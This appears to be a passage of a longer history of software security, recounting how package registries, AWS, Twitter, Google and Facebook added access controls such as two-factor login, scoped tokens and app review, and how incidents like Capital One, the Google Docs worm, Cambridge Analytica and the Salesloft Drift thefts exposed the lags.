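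PyPI, the main registry for Python, opened in 2003, and npm, the main one for JavaScript, opened in 2010. Anyone could open an account and publish. A password was enough to release a new version of a package, even one that millions of projects used. The registries put no limits on what a package could do, so its code ran with the permissions of whoever had installed it.

npm offered two-factor login in 2017 and PyPI in 2019. npm made it compulsory for the maintainers of its most widely used packages in stages during 2022, while PyPI extended the requirement to everyone who published from 1 January 2024. A second factor protects a person who logs in, but many projects publish automatically. A build service, a computer that tests and packages the code, uploads each new version while nobody is watching. It cannot type in a code from a phone, so maintainers gave it a token, which often remained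 valid for months or years. A thief who copied the token could publish without logging in.

*Trusted publishing* removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry once which project and build process may publish a package. For each release, the build service proves which process it is running and receives a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced this in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub, which owns npm, had intended to let developers adopt it at their own pace.

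| Control | PyPI | Lag from 2003 | npm | Lag from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login available | 2019 | 16 years | 2017 | 7 years |
| Two-factor login mandatory | January 2024, for all publishers | About 20 years | 2022, for the most-used packages | 12 years |
| Trusted publishing available | April 2023 | About 20 years | July 2025 | 15 years |

These lags make PyPI look worse than it was, since hardly any website offered two-factor login in 2003. It is fairer to criticize both registries for being slow to require it after they had built it.

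### The npm worm of September 2025

On 14 September 2025, two months after npm introduced trusted publishing, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by copying itself). It used install scripts, which are commands that npm ran automatically while installing a package. When a programmer installed an infected package, the script searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm token, it could publish infected versions of that programmer's own packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

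GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. It also announced that it would abolish the old "classic" tokens, limit publishing tokens to seven days, and require a second factor for anyone publishing from their own computer. Revoking a token stops both a thief and any legitimate build service that uses it, so GitHub planned to make the changes gradually.

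According to OffSeq's *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider*, GitHub revoked all classic npm tokens in December 2025. Logging in now produced a token that typically lasted two hours (The Hacker News, 2026), and publishing with it required a second factor by default. But developers could still give build services tokens that bypassed the second factor. On 19 May 2026, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*, GitHub cancelled those that could publish packages, and some projects' automatic releases failed until maintainers fixed them.

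It did so after a new wave of attacks. On 11 May, attackers broke into the build process of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the attackers had not needed a stolen credential. The malicious versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because TanStack's own build process had produced them. Trusted publishing removes the need for long-lived tokens, which can be stolen, but it makes the build process a more valuable target.

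GitHub described its next steps in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), and some of them are automatic. If the maintainer of a widely used package changes their email address or logs in with a recovery code, the account cannot publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice a theft. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, waits three days before suggesting a new version, except for security fixes. Staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, holds each new version until a person approves it with a second factor. It would make an attack like the one on TanStack much harder, but maintainers have to turn it on, and the low uptake of Jetpack suggests that many will not.

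In June 2026 GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm would stop running install scripts unless the user approved them. This blocks the method Shai-Hulud used to spread so quickly. But malicious code can still run when the programmer runs the finished software, and npm does not limit a package to a list of permissions the way Chrome limits an extension.

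## Cloud accounts and access management, 2006 to 2026

Cloud services rent out storage and computing power over the internet. A customer's programs send requests such as "store this file" or "start a server", and the cloud company bills the customer's account. One account may hold all of a company's data, but Amazon let customers store files and start servers for about four years before it let them give different users of an account different permissions.

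Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched its storage service, S3, on 14 March 2006. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon S3* (2006), developers could store and retrieve any amount of data from anywhere on the web. EC2, which rents servers by the hour, followed that August.

### One set of keys

Each account had a secret key, which programs used to sign every request. AWS computed the signature again with its own copy of the key and carried out the request if the two matched. EC2 commands used a second key, which also came with the account. Anyone who had these keys could do anything the owner could, including deleting all the files.

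Garfinkel, who had kept Exploder online in 1996, gave an early warning in *Commodity Grid Computing with Amazon's S3 and EC2* (2007), which called Amazon's system for checking identity "a steel bunker built on a foundation of quicksand". The signatures were sound, but customers downloaded their keys from Amazon's website with an ordinary username and password, and Amazon would reset a forgotten password by email. Anyone who controlled a customer's email could therefore get the keys. Garfinkel found the services good enough for his own research, but not for serious e-commerce.

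S3 did let the owner of a *bucket*, Amazon's name for a top-level storage folder, give up to 100 other accounts permission to read it. But permissions applied to whole accounts, so five developers at the same company had to share its keys or open separate accounts. If they shared keys and one of them left, the company could only be sure of shutting that person out by replacing the keys on every laptop and server.

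In *Amazon S3 for Science Grids*, Palankar, Iamnitchi and colleagues tested in 2007 whether large physics projects could use S3. Garfinkel was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent second opinion. They found that S3 could log requests to a bucket, but that a scientist could not give a program access to only one dataset. AWS also offered no spending limit, so an attacker or a faulty program could run up charges until the credit card stopped working. Customers could build their own system of users and permissions on an EC2 server and make everyone go through it, but Amazon did not supply one.

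### Users and policies

On 2 September 2010, nearly four and a half years after S3 opened, AWS released a preview of Identity and Access Management (IAM) (AWS, 2010). Customers could create several users within one account, each with their own keys and permissions, and disable one user without affecting the others. AWS made IAM generally available in May 2011, just over five years after S3 opened.

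Eric Hammond's *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)*, published on Alestic a few hours after the preview appeared, showed what had changed. Many customers ran a script on their server that regularly made a snapshot, a backup copy of a disk. The script needed AWS keys, and until then the only ones available were the master keys, so customers left them in a file on the server. An attacker who broke into that server could then damage everything else in the account and charge new servers to the owner's credit card.

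With IAM, Hammond created a user called "snapshotter" that could only make snapshots. Anyone who stole its keys could still make unwanted snapshots, which cost money to store, but could not delete a file or start a server. Setting this up took two commands, not counting the software installation.

The permissions are in a *policy*, a short text that AWS checks whenever it receives a request. Hammond's policy, with a condition added, would look like this:

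| Part of the policy | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | The user "snapshotter" |
| Effect | Allow |
| Action | Create a snapshot |
| Resource | Any disk in the account |
| Condition | Only if the request comes from the server's own address |

If the script tries to delete a disk, AWS denies the request because no policy allows it. Under this rule, called *default deny*, a new user can do nothing until somebody grants a permission. AWS also denies a request if one policy allows the action and another forbids it. The condition in the example would stop a thief who copied the keys to a laptop elsewhere, but not one who used them from the server itself.

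AWS's announcement of the general release, *IAM*, includes a sample policy with a format version dated 17 October 2008. Amazon had probably designed at least part of the policy language almost two years before the preview, so a failure to think of such a language does not fully explain the delay.

Programs that used the old keys kept working after IAM arrived, and customers could switch to new keys without rewriting code. Amazon avoided the breakage that Mozilla caused when it replaced Firefox's extension system. But customers could ignore IAM and keep using the master keys. According to AWS's *Document history for IAM*, Amazon added advice to its manual as late as October 2021 on creating administrative users instead of using the *root user*, the original login with full power over the account.

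### Credentials that expire

IAM limited what a stolen key could do, but the key still worked until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled it. In August 2011 Amazon introduced temporary credentials, which expire automatically.

AWS gave the example of a company whose employees save reports in S3. When an employee opens the reporting program, a company service checks the staff directory and asks AWS for credentials, specifying what the employee may do and for how long, from 1 to 36 hours. The credentials cannot carry more permissions than the AWS user that requested them. Once they expire, S3 rejects them and the program has to ask for new ones. Scoped tokens on the web work similarly.

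Programs on servers got a similar arrangement in June 2012, when Amazon introduced *roles* for EC2. A role is a set of permissions without permanent keys. The customer assigns a role to a server, and any program there can request temporary credentials from an internal address. AWS replaces the credentials before they expire. Hammond's script would no longer need a file of keys. Companies later reused such roles for AI agents.

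Roles made revocation depend much less on somebody remembering to do it. Cancelling a leaked permanent key, like cancelling an npm token, also stops the legitimate programs that use it. With a role, a copied credential stops working within hours even if nobody knows about the theft, while the legitimate program keeps receiving new ones. This doesn't help if the thief still has access to the server, because they can collect new credentials from the internal address as easily as the program can.

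### From available to default

The dates up to 2012, and the one for organisation-wide limits, come mostly from AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* (2021), its own history of IAM:

| Control | When it existed | Lag from the launch of S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions between accounts | By February 2007 | 11 months at most |
| Users and policies, preview | September 2010 | About 4½ years |
| Users and policies, general release | May 2011 | Just over 5 years |
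| Temporary credentials | August 2011 | 5 years and 5 months |
| Roles for servers | June 2012 | 6 years and 3 months |
| Activity log for an account, available | November 2013 | 7 years and 8 months |
| Activity log for an account, default | August 2017 | 11 years and 5 months |
| Organisation-wide limits | February 2017 | Nearly 11 years |
| Block on public storage, available | November 2018 | 12 years and 8 months |
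| Block on public storage, default for new buckets | April 2023 | 17 years |
| Second factor for the root user, mandatory | May 2024 to June 2025, in stages | 18 to 19 years |

Some of these figures are unfair to Amazon. Organisation-wide limits let a company set rules for all its accounts, such as a ban on starting servers outside Europe. Hardly anyone needed them in 2006, because most customers had one account.

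The delay between offering a control and making it the default is harder to excuse. Amazon's storage buckets were private by default, but customers could open them to the whole internet, and many companies accidentally exposed confidential files this way. From November 2018 customers could turn on a block that overrode any such setting, but Amazon took more than four years to turn it on by default for new buckets. Existing buckets kept their old settings, and owners could still turn the block off to make a bucket public, for example to host a website's pictures.

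By May 2011, customers could protect the root user, the most powerful login in an AWS account, with a second factor. Amazon began to require one only in May 2024, at least thirteen years later. Ordinary IAM users had no default password standard until Amazon set one in November 2020.

Amazon may have been cautious about requiring a second factor partly because a customer who loses the device can be locked out. Until November 2022, a user could register only one device, so losing a phone could cut off access to a company's servers. Amazon then raised the limit to eight, and in 2023 it announced that it would require a second factor for root users.

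### The Capital One breach

By 2019 AWS had users, policies, roles, logs and organisation-wide limits. Capital One, an American bank, still lost the data of about 100 million people, partly because one of its AWS roles had too many permissions.

The role belonged to a web application firewall, a filter meant to block harmful requests to a website. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) described how Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned AWS customers' servers for firewalls with a particular configuration error. The error let an outsider send commands that the server then carried out. Security specialists call this *server-side request forgery*, because the server makes a request that an outsider has forged.

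*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019) sets out the FBI's evidence. Thompson kept three commands in a file. The first obtained credentials for the firewall's role, the second listed the bank's more than 700 buckets, and the third copied data from the buckets that the role could read. On 22 March 2019 she used the commands to copy credit card applications.

AWS received valid credentials and a request that the policy allowed, so it supplied the data. The bank's logs suggest that the firewall had not needed this access. The role did not ordinarily list buckets, and it opened one of the stolen files at no other time between 1 January and 20 July. If the policy had allowed only the firewall's everyday work, Thompson could have taken the same credentials and got much less data.

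Expiring credentials did not stop Thompson either, because she could obtain new ones through the same faulty firewall. She listed the buckets again on 21 April, a month after the first theft. The logs recorded her commands, but Capital One learned of the leak from a stranger's email on 17 July, almost four months after she copied the applications.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving to the cloud without effectively assessing the risks and for being slow to correct the problems. The accompanying *Consent Order* (OCC, 2020) added that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and that the bank had not dealt effectively with alerts. The order did not discuss the role assigned to the firewall, so the evidence that its permissions were excessive comes from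 the FBI and Amazon.

In August 2019 Amazon's cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren still argued that Amazon shared some responsibility and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. CIO Dive reported that their main comparison was with Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which they said had compulsory protection against forged requests while Amazon's did not. A researcher had recommended similar precautions to AWS in August 2018.

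Schmidt was right about the permissions, but the number of victims supports the senators' argument. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), an appeal over her sentence, reports that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. She also used stolen credentials to start servers that mined cryptocurrency for her at the victims' expense. Some of the other organisations may have kept their data because their roles had narrower permissions, although the judges did not explain the difference. A protection built into the platform would do more than separate advice to each customer when 200 of them are open to the same attack.

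Amazon introduced a protection against forged requests in November 2019, but customers had to turn it on. The next month it released a tool that finds data accessible to the public or to other accounts. That tool would not have flagged Capital One's role, which belonged to the bank's own account. A feature released in April 2021 was more relevant, because it drafts a narrow policy from the record of what a user or role has done. By then customers had been writing policies for more than ten years. A cautious engineer had good reason to grant too much, since a missing permission stops a program immediately while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble.

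### Did early customers need the controls?

In its August 2011 post, Amazon explained the original design by comparing an AWS account to a hotel. It said early customers were often startups or individuals, for whom a single master key was enough. Larger organisations came later and needed the equivalent of staff badges and guests' key cards.

This account of the customers is partly true. Amazon's *The earliest AWS customers who helped build the cloud* says that Stardust@home, in which volunteers searched millions of images for interstellar dust, tried S3 before its launch. A small research group may reasonably prefer, as Garfinkel did, a cheap service with one key to a better-protected one that does not exist yet.

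But Amazon sought larger customers from the first day. *An Amazon Storage Space For Developers* (Boulton, 2006) reported at the launch that Amazon suggested S3 to corporations for off-site backups. Palankar and colleagues wrote that its users already ranged from people at home to large enterprises.

Programs need separate permissions as well as people, so the defence is also wrong to assume that only organisations with many employees need them. Even a person with one server who ran a backup script like Hammond's had to leave the master keys where an intruder could find them. In May 2011, Amazon advised customers to start using IAM while they had only one developer and one application.

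Other cloud companies with larger customers did not always add detailed access controls faster. Google Cloud had three broad roles for each project (owner, editor and viewer) until it added finer ones in about 2016. The finer roles came two or three years after it fully opened its server rental service in December 2013, but about eight years after it first let outsiders run programs on App Engine.

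Microsoft's Azure is the better test because it had Amazon's example to follow for most of the time it lacked finer permissions. It opened commercially in February 2010, seven months before Amazon previewed IAM. Microsoft's *Role-based access control in Azure Preview portal* (2014) announced a preview of them in September 2014. eWeek reported that until the general release in October 2015, anyone managing part of Azure had to be given full control of an entire subscription, although finer permissions were the top request from customers considering Azure for their businesses. Gill (2015), a manager on the project, promised that customers would soon be able to define their own roles, and Microsoft's *General availability* (2016) announced that feature in January 2016. Azure took five years and eight months from its commercial opening to the general release of finer permissions, about half a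 year longer than Amazon.

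## Web services acting for their users, 2006 to 2026: Twitter, Google and Facebook

Amazon's early customers left their master keys on servers for their own programs to use. Around the same time, ordinary web users were giving their passwords to other companies. A new social network would offer to find a person's friends, ask for the password to their email account, log in as that person and copy the address book. This looked to the email provider like a login by the account's owner.

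A standard called OAuth replaced shared passwords with tokens, and the protocols that connect AI agents to tools now rely on it. Tokens made access much easier to limit and withdraw. But each platform still had to decide which apps to admit and whose data a user could give away, and Google and Facebook took years to tighten their rules on both.

### What a shared password made impossible

Suppose Jane keeps her photos on one website and wants another company to print a few of them. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed what goes wrong if she gives the printing company her password:

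- The company gets access to everything in her account, for as long as the password works. She cannot limit it to certain photos or to one week.
- She can withdraw access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other service she gave it to.
- The company has to store the password, typically in readable form, because it needs to send it again later. A thief who breaks into the company can then open Jane's account.

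The photo site also cannot identify the printing company, because all the company's requests appear to come from Jane. If the company misbehaves, the site cannot block it without blocking her too.

Better methods existed by 2006. The photo site Flickr issued tokens limited to reading, writing or deleting, and Google and Yahoo had their own token systems. But each system worked differently, so a developer connecting to five sites had to write five sets of code. According to WebPlatform's *OAuth*, Blaine Cook of Twitter started work on a common standard, OAuth, in November 2006. Hammer-Lahav (2010) acknowledged in *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* that the standard's designers had modelled it on the existing private systems.

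### How an OAuth exchange works

In the current version of OAuth, the usual exchange between Jane, the photo site and the printing company goes as follows:

1. **Registration.** The printing company registers with the photo site in advance and receives an identifier and a secret.
2. **Request.** When Jane asks for prints, the company sends her browser to the photo site, together with its identifier and the scope it wants, such as "read photos".
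3. **Consent.** Jane logs in at the photo site, which shows her the company's name and the scope. She approves or refuses.
4. **Token.** The photo site sends her browser back to the company with a temporary code. The company's server presents the code and its own secret to the photo site, which replies with an access token. The token never passes through Jane's browser, where another program might copy it.
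5. **Use.** The company attaches the token to each request, and the photo site checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request.
6. **Expiry.** The access token may last only an hour. The photo site can also issue a *refresh token*, which the company exchanges for new access tokens without asking Jane again.
7. **Revocation.** Jane can cancel her approval in the photo site's settings without affecting her other apps.

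These features arrived at different times. OAuth 1.0 was stable in October 2007. In June 2009 its designers revised it to fix a flaw that let an attacker start a request, trick someone else into approving it and then gain access to that person's account. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued the revised version in April 2010, still without scopes. Hammer-Lahav wrote that most applications needed finer limits, such as read-only access, and advised each site to build its own.

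OAuth 2.0 made scope part of the standard in October 2012, five years after version 1.0 became stable, but it was less strict about how apps use tokens. Under version 1.0, an app normally signed each request with a secret, so a thief who intercepted only the token could not use it. Most services that adopted version 2.0 accept the token without a signature.

Refresh tokens also weaken the protection of expiry, because they may work for months or years. Someone who steals one, usually along with the app's own secret, can keep getting new access tokens while Jane has no reason to check her settings.

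The IETF published a standard for revocation in August 2013, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). Users could already cancel an app's access on many sites. The standard let an app cancel its own token, for example when a user uninstalled the app, so that forgotten permissions did not remain in force.

Cancellation does not always take effect immediately. Some access tokens carry their own scope and expiry date under a digital signature, so the server that holds the photos can check them without contacting the server that issued them. This saves time, but the server holding the photos may continue to accept a token after it has been cancelled. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested short-lived access tokens as one solution, since the delay then lasts no longer than the token. They also noted that the standard was not, in general, a defence against token theft.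 An app can cancel a stolen token only if its owner knows about the theft.

### Twitter turns off passwords

Twitter opened its interface to outside programs in September 2006. Apps used "basic authentication", sending the user's username and password with every request. One of Twitter's own engineers started the OAuth standard two months later, but developers could not use it on Twitter until a public test in early 2009. In October 2008, Hammer-Lahav (2008) listed Google, Yahoo, Netflix and MySpace among the companies that had adopted OAuth. Twitter was not named, though the list ended with "many others".

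In December 2009 Twitter told developers it would abandon passwords. Many apps still used them in August 2010, because passwords were much simpler to program. In *Twitter API & the Basic Auth Shutdown*, Singletary (2010) admitted that the change made Twitter's interface significantly harder to work with, and set out a timetable that would make passwords less useful each day.

An ordinary app that used passwords could make 150 requests an hour to read data, enough to check for new messages every 24 seconds. From 17 August 2010, Twitter cut this limit by 15 every weekday. By 27 August, the limit was 15 requests an hour, and an app could check only every four minutes. Twitter also turned off password access for ten minutes at a time so that developers could see what would break. It ended password access for good on 31 August, at 16:26 UTC.

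The falling limit was a clever way to reach developers who had ignored the announcements, because their users would start complaining before the app stopped working. But it applied only to reading, so an app that only posted messages worked normally until the last day, apart from the short tests. Small scripts often only post messages, and their owners were the least likely to follow news for developers.

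One of them replied to Singletary's *On the demise of basic authentication* (2010), which announced the shutdown. He wrote that he wasn't a developer but used scripts to automate his Twitter feeds, and that Twitter's email had reached his 11 accounts two days after the change. Another user, who had been reading the developers' mailing list for some time, answered that there had been plenty of notice. A third posted the few lines of code the hobbyist needed, and by the next morning the problem was solved. Others took longer. One man who wanted his events calendar to send a few messages registered his app and collected four keys, but still got an error.

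The change gave users control over each app. Twitter told them that they could see every app they had approved on one settings page and revoke any app's access, and that apps would keep working after a password change. Keeping apps connected was convenient in 2010, but it later became a problem because a person who discovers an intruder usually changes the password first.

### Twitter's exception for itself

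Twitter did not apply the shutdown to old versions of its own Android app. Made of Bugs' *Dear Twitter*, written by a developer of a small messaging program, showed this with a test in September 2010. When the developer sent a request with a password, Twitter returned a limit of zero requests per hour. When the developer added "source=twitterandroid" to the address, the limit returned to 150. Any program could add the same text, so anyone who knew about the exception could use it.

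The developer was angry with Twitter for other reasons, but the test's output is hard to dispute. Twitter presumably made the exception to spare people who had not updated its app, though users of other companies' apps would have wanted the same exception. Phones running the old Twitter app also kept sending passwords, so their users still faced the old risk.

The main complaint in *Dear Twitter* was about how Twitter identified apps. Twitter gave each app a key and a secret, which let Twitter recognize and shut off an app that sent spam. This works if the secret stays on a company's server, but an app that runs on people's own computers has to contain the secret in every copy, and anybody can extract it. Hammer-Lahav had warned that sites should not rely on these secrets alone to identify such apps.

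Twitter relied on these secrets anyway and told developers to do their best to hide them. When it discovered that the messaging program's secret was public, it cancelled the key, and the program stopped working for all its users. The program's small developer had been open about the secret, which nobody could have kept hidden. According to *Dear Twitter*, the secret of Twitter's own Android app had also appeared online, but Twitter had apparently not cancelled that one, so an impostor could pose as the app.

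### The Google Docs worm of 2017

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an email from someone they knew, apparently inviting them to open a Google document. *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs* (Zdrnja, 2017) showed that the link went to Google's real website, at an address beginning with accounts.google.com, so the common advice to check the address before logging in would not have helped.

Google's page showed a request for access from an app called "Google Docs". The attacker, not Google, had created the app, given it that name and registered it with Google, according to Gizmodo. ScienceAlert reported that people who approved the request let the attacker read, send and delete their email and manage their contacts. The app then sent the same invitation to everyone in their address book.

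The worm spread quickly, but Google stopped it centrally by disabling the app and, according to Google (2017), revoking all the access that the attacker had received. This took about an hour, and fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected, according to a company statement quoted by TNW (2017). The press calculated the often-repeated figure of one million victims from that percentage, so it is an upper limit. Users who acted before Google did had to find the false app in their settings and remove it. SecurityWeek pointed out that changing a password made no difference, because the attacker was not using one.

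Google's scopes worked throughout, since the app could do only what its victims had approved. The failure was in identity, because people need to know who will be reading their mail before they let an app read it, and the only evidence on the page was a name the attacker had typed. ActiveX had the opposite weakness, since it identified a program's signer but did not limit what the program could do.

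OAuth's designers had known about this gap for years. In late 2011, a developer warned on their mailing list that someone could register a malicious app under a respected organization's name, and that the real login page would make it look trustworthy. A contributor named Mark agreed that the official threat analysis did not cover this. He offered to add it, but said the standard left app registration to each company. This was reasonable, since a technical standard cannot decide who is entitled to call an app "Google Docs", but it meant that Google had to check this itself.

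Eight days after the attack, Google announced in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017) that it would look for misleading names when developers registered an app or changed its details. It would also assess the risk of new web apps that requested users' data. If an app seemed risky, nobody outside its development team could approve it until a person at Google had reviewed it. The review was supposed to take three to seven business days.

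In July 2017 Google added further protections, aimed at apps it had not verified. Later it limited how many new users an app could gain in a day and how fast, as eWeek's *Google Rolls Out New Measure To Protect Against OAuth Abuse* reported. This limit would have slowed the worm even if a reviewer had missed its false name. In 2018 Google started Project Strobe, a wider review of outside developers' access, which led to stricter policies for Gmail data. ADTmag's *Google Publishes App OAuth Verification Guidance* (2019) described the instructions for developers who had to submit their apps for verification.

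These checks made a repeat of the 2017 worm less likely, but smaller attacks continued. The Cyberhaven employee who lost control of his company's browser extension in December 2024 had approved an app on a genuine Google page. In September 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (IC3, 2026) that attackers had been using this method against prominent people and their families since late 2025. They posed as officials or journalists and sent a link to what looked like a shared file. The victim logged in to a real service, such as Google's or Microsoft's, and approved an app with a harmless-sounding name. Some victims then changed their passwords and assumed they were safe. Because such attacks target only a few chosen people, they stay well below any limit on an app's growth.

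### Facebook and other people's data

The victims on Google had at least approved access to their own mailboxes, whereas Facebook users could approve access to their friends' information. After Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in May 2007, an app could obtain data about a user's friends as well as the user. If someone installed a birthday calendar or a quiz, its developer might receive their friends' birthdays, interests or photos, even though the friends had never heard of the app. The friends could restrict this in their privacy settings, but only if they knew the setting existed.

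From 2010, Facebook's apps had to list the kinds of data they wanted. This helped the person installing the app, but not their friends, who never saw the list. A scope can limit which data an app gets, but it doesn't ensure that the platform asks the person whose data it is.

*The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* (Spehar, 2014) announced a redesign on 30 April 2014. People had told Facebook they were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. In future, each person would decide what to share about themselves. An app could get a list of only those friends of the user who also used the app and had agreed to this. People could refuse individual permissions, and Facebook would review any app that wanted more than a public profile, an email address and the list of friends. The reviewers tried out each app to see whether it had a good use for the data.

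New apps had to follow these rules at once, but existing apps had a year to adapt because Facebook wanted to avoid breaking apps that people used every day. An existing app kept its old permissions until 30 April 2015, even if reviewers had already rejected them (Manole, 2015, *Login Review and API v2.0 Migration Reminder*). During that year, Facebook therefore continued to supply data that its own staff had decided the apps should not have.

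Two days before the deadline, Cross (2015) reported in *What to Expect on April 30* that Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps. Apps that used the new login requested half as many permissions on average. People approved common requests more than 97% of the time, so their refusals can't have mattered much, and most of the improvement came from developers asking for less. The share of people who completed the login also rose by 11 percentage points. These are Facebook's own figures, and the apps that switched early may not have been typical. Still, the figures suggest that many apps had been collecting data they did not need, and that asking for less did not drive people away.

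| Control | Platform | When it existed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for each app, available | Twitter | Early 2009 | About 2½ years |
| Tokens for each app, mandatory | Twitter | August 2010, except for Twitter's own old app | Nearly 4 years |
| Review of risky apps before users could approve them | Google | May 2017 | At least 8½ years after Google adopted OAuth |
| List of the data an app wants | Facebook | 2010 | About 3 years |
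| Friends' own consent, for new apps | Facebook | April 2014 | Nearly 7 years |
| Friends' own consent, for most existing apps | Facebook | April 2015 | Nearly 8 years |

### Cambridge Analytica: revoking access and recalling data

Revoking an app's access stops it from getting more data, but the platform has no technical means of retrieving or destroying copies already on someone else's computer. On 30 April 2015 Facebook closed the interface that supplied friends' photos, but developers who had used it for years still had whatever they had saved.

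Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, was one of those developers. He ran a personality quiz on Facebook called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people installed it, and through them he obtained data on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's rules prohibited this, but he had collected the data with permissions that Facebook offered to developers generally.

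He also benefited from the one-year grace period. In May 2014 Facebook's reviewers rejected his request for broader permissions under the new system, but because his app already existed, it could keep using the old interface, including its access to friends' data, until the deadline.

The Guardian reported on the data transfer in December 2015. Facebook banned the app and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and both certified that they had done so. In March 2018, the New York Times and the Observer reported that copies still existed. Facebook had relied on the firm's word for more than two years. It could have demanded an inspection earlier, but an inspector who finds nothing on a company's computers cannot rule out a copy elsewhere.

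Later that month, Facebook began to require a review before new apps could obtain even a user's list of friends. In *Facebook API Now Requires Review for user_friends Permission*, Freitag noticed the change by comparing old copies of Facebook's documentation, and found that older apps apparently kept the permission without a review. The new requirement was a sensible precaution, but it could not affect the data Kogan had collected four years earlier.

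In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier order not to mislead people about their privacy. Facebook had accepted that order to settle a 2011 FTC complaint that people who limited their posts to friends were unknowingly sharing them with their friends' apps. The FTC also found that Facebook had let some favoured developers continue to use friends' data after April 2015, so the last lag in the table is longer for those developers' apps.

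The new order required Facebook to supervise outside developers more closely and cut off those who would not certify that they followed its rules. Separate settlements required Kogan and the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data they still held. Legal orders like these are the nearest thing to recalling data that has already been shared. They can deter and punish, but only people a court can reach, and someone still has to find the copies.

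Platforms should set strict limits before data leaves their systems. A platform may be able to cancel an overly broad permission in a day, but cancelling it does not recover the data that apps took during the years they used it. A lag in adding controls therefore does more lasting harm on a platform that gives out data than on one where programs only use it temporarily.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

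By 2025 OAuth users were often companies that had connected dozens of online services to one another. One such service was Drift, an AI chatbot from the software company Salesloft that answers visitors on corporate websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own clients, so that the chatbot could save details of potential buyers. Each connection gave Drift tokens, including refresh tokens, that let it return to the customer's records as needed.

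An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and stole the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services.

Between 8 and 18 August the thief used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, stressed that the attack did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Salesforce had received valid tokens from an app that its customers had approved. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Strong passwords and compulsory two-factor login would not have protected them, because Drift was holding their tokens.

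On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Salesloft's public notice that day mentioned a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Customers who read only that notice had no particular reason to check whether data had been taken until Google's warning six days later.

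They had good reason to hurry. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief was mainly after more credentials and had searched the copied records for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customer records contain such credentials because people paste them into support requests. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any keys the thief found there, so every customer had to search its own records for keys and replace them. Larsen warned separately that the thief might already have the data even though the tokens no longer worked. The inability to recall data by revoking access was therefore also a security problem, since the copied data could open other systems.

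The first revocation was also incomplete. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of companies' Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as stolen. The scopes did limit the damage here, because the thief could open only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

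Shorter-lived permissions would have helped, and Larsen and colleagues recommended setting a time limit on Salesforce sessions. But a chatbot that has to save a sales lead overnight cannot wait for an employee to approve the connection again, so companies tend to choose permissions that last indefinitely. These can remain valid years after the person who approved them has left the company.

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reported similar thefts through Gainsight and Klue, two other services that companies connect to Salesforce. Microsoft responded with tools that watch connected apps for unusual behaviour and rate the risk of their permissions. *The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, October 2026) described a general shift from stealing passwords to stealing tokens as more companies adopt two-factor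 login. It advised companies to let only administrators approve new apps, because they can check who is asking. This does not help when attackers steal tokens from an app that the administrator was right to approve, as happened to Drift's customers.

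## Phone app stores, 2005 to 2026

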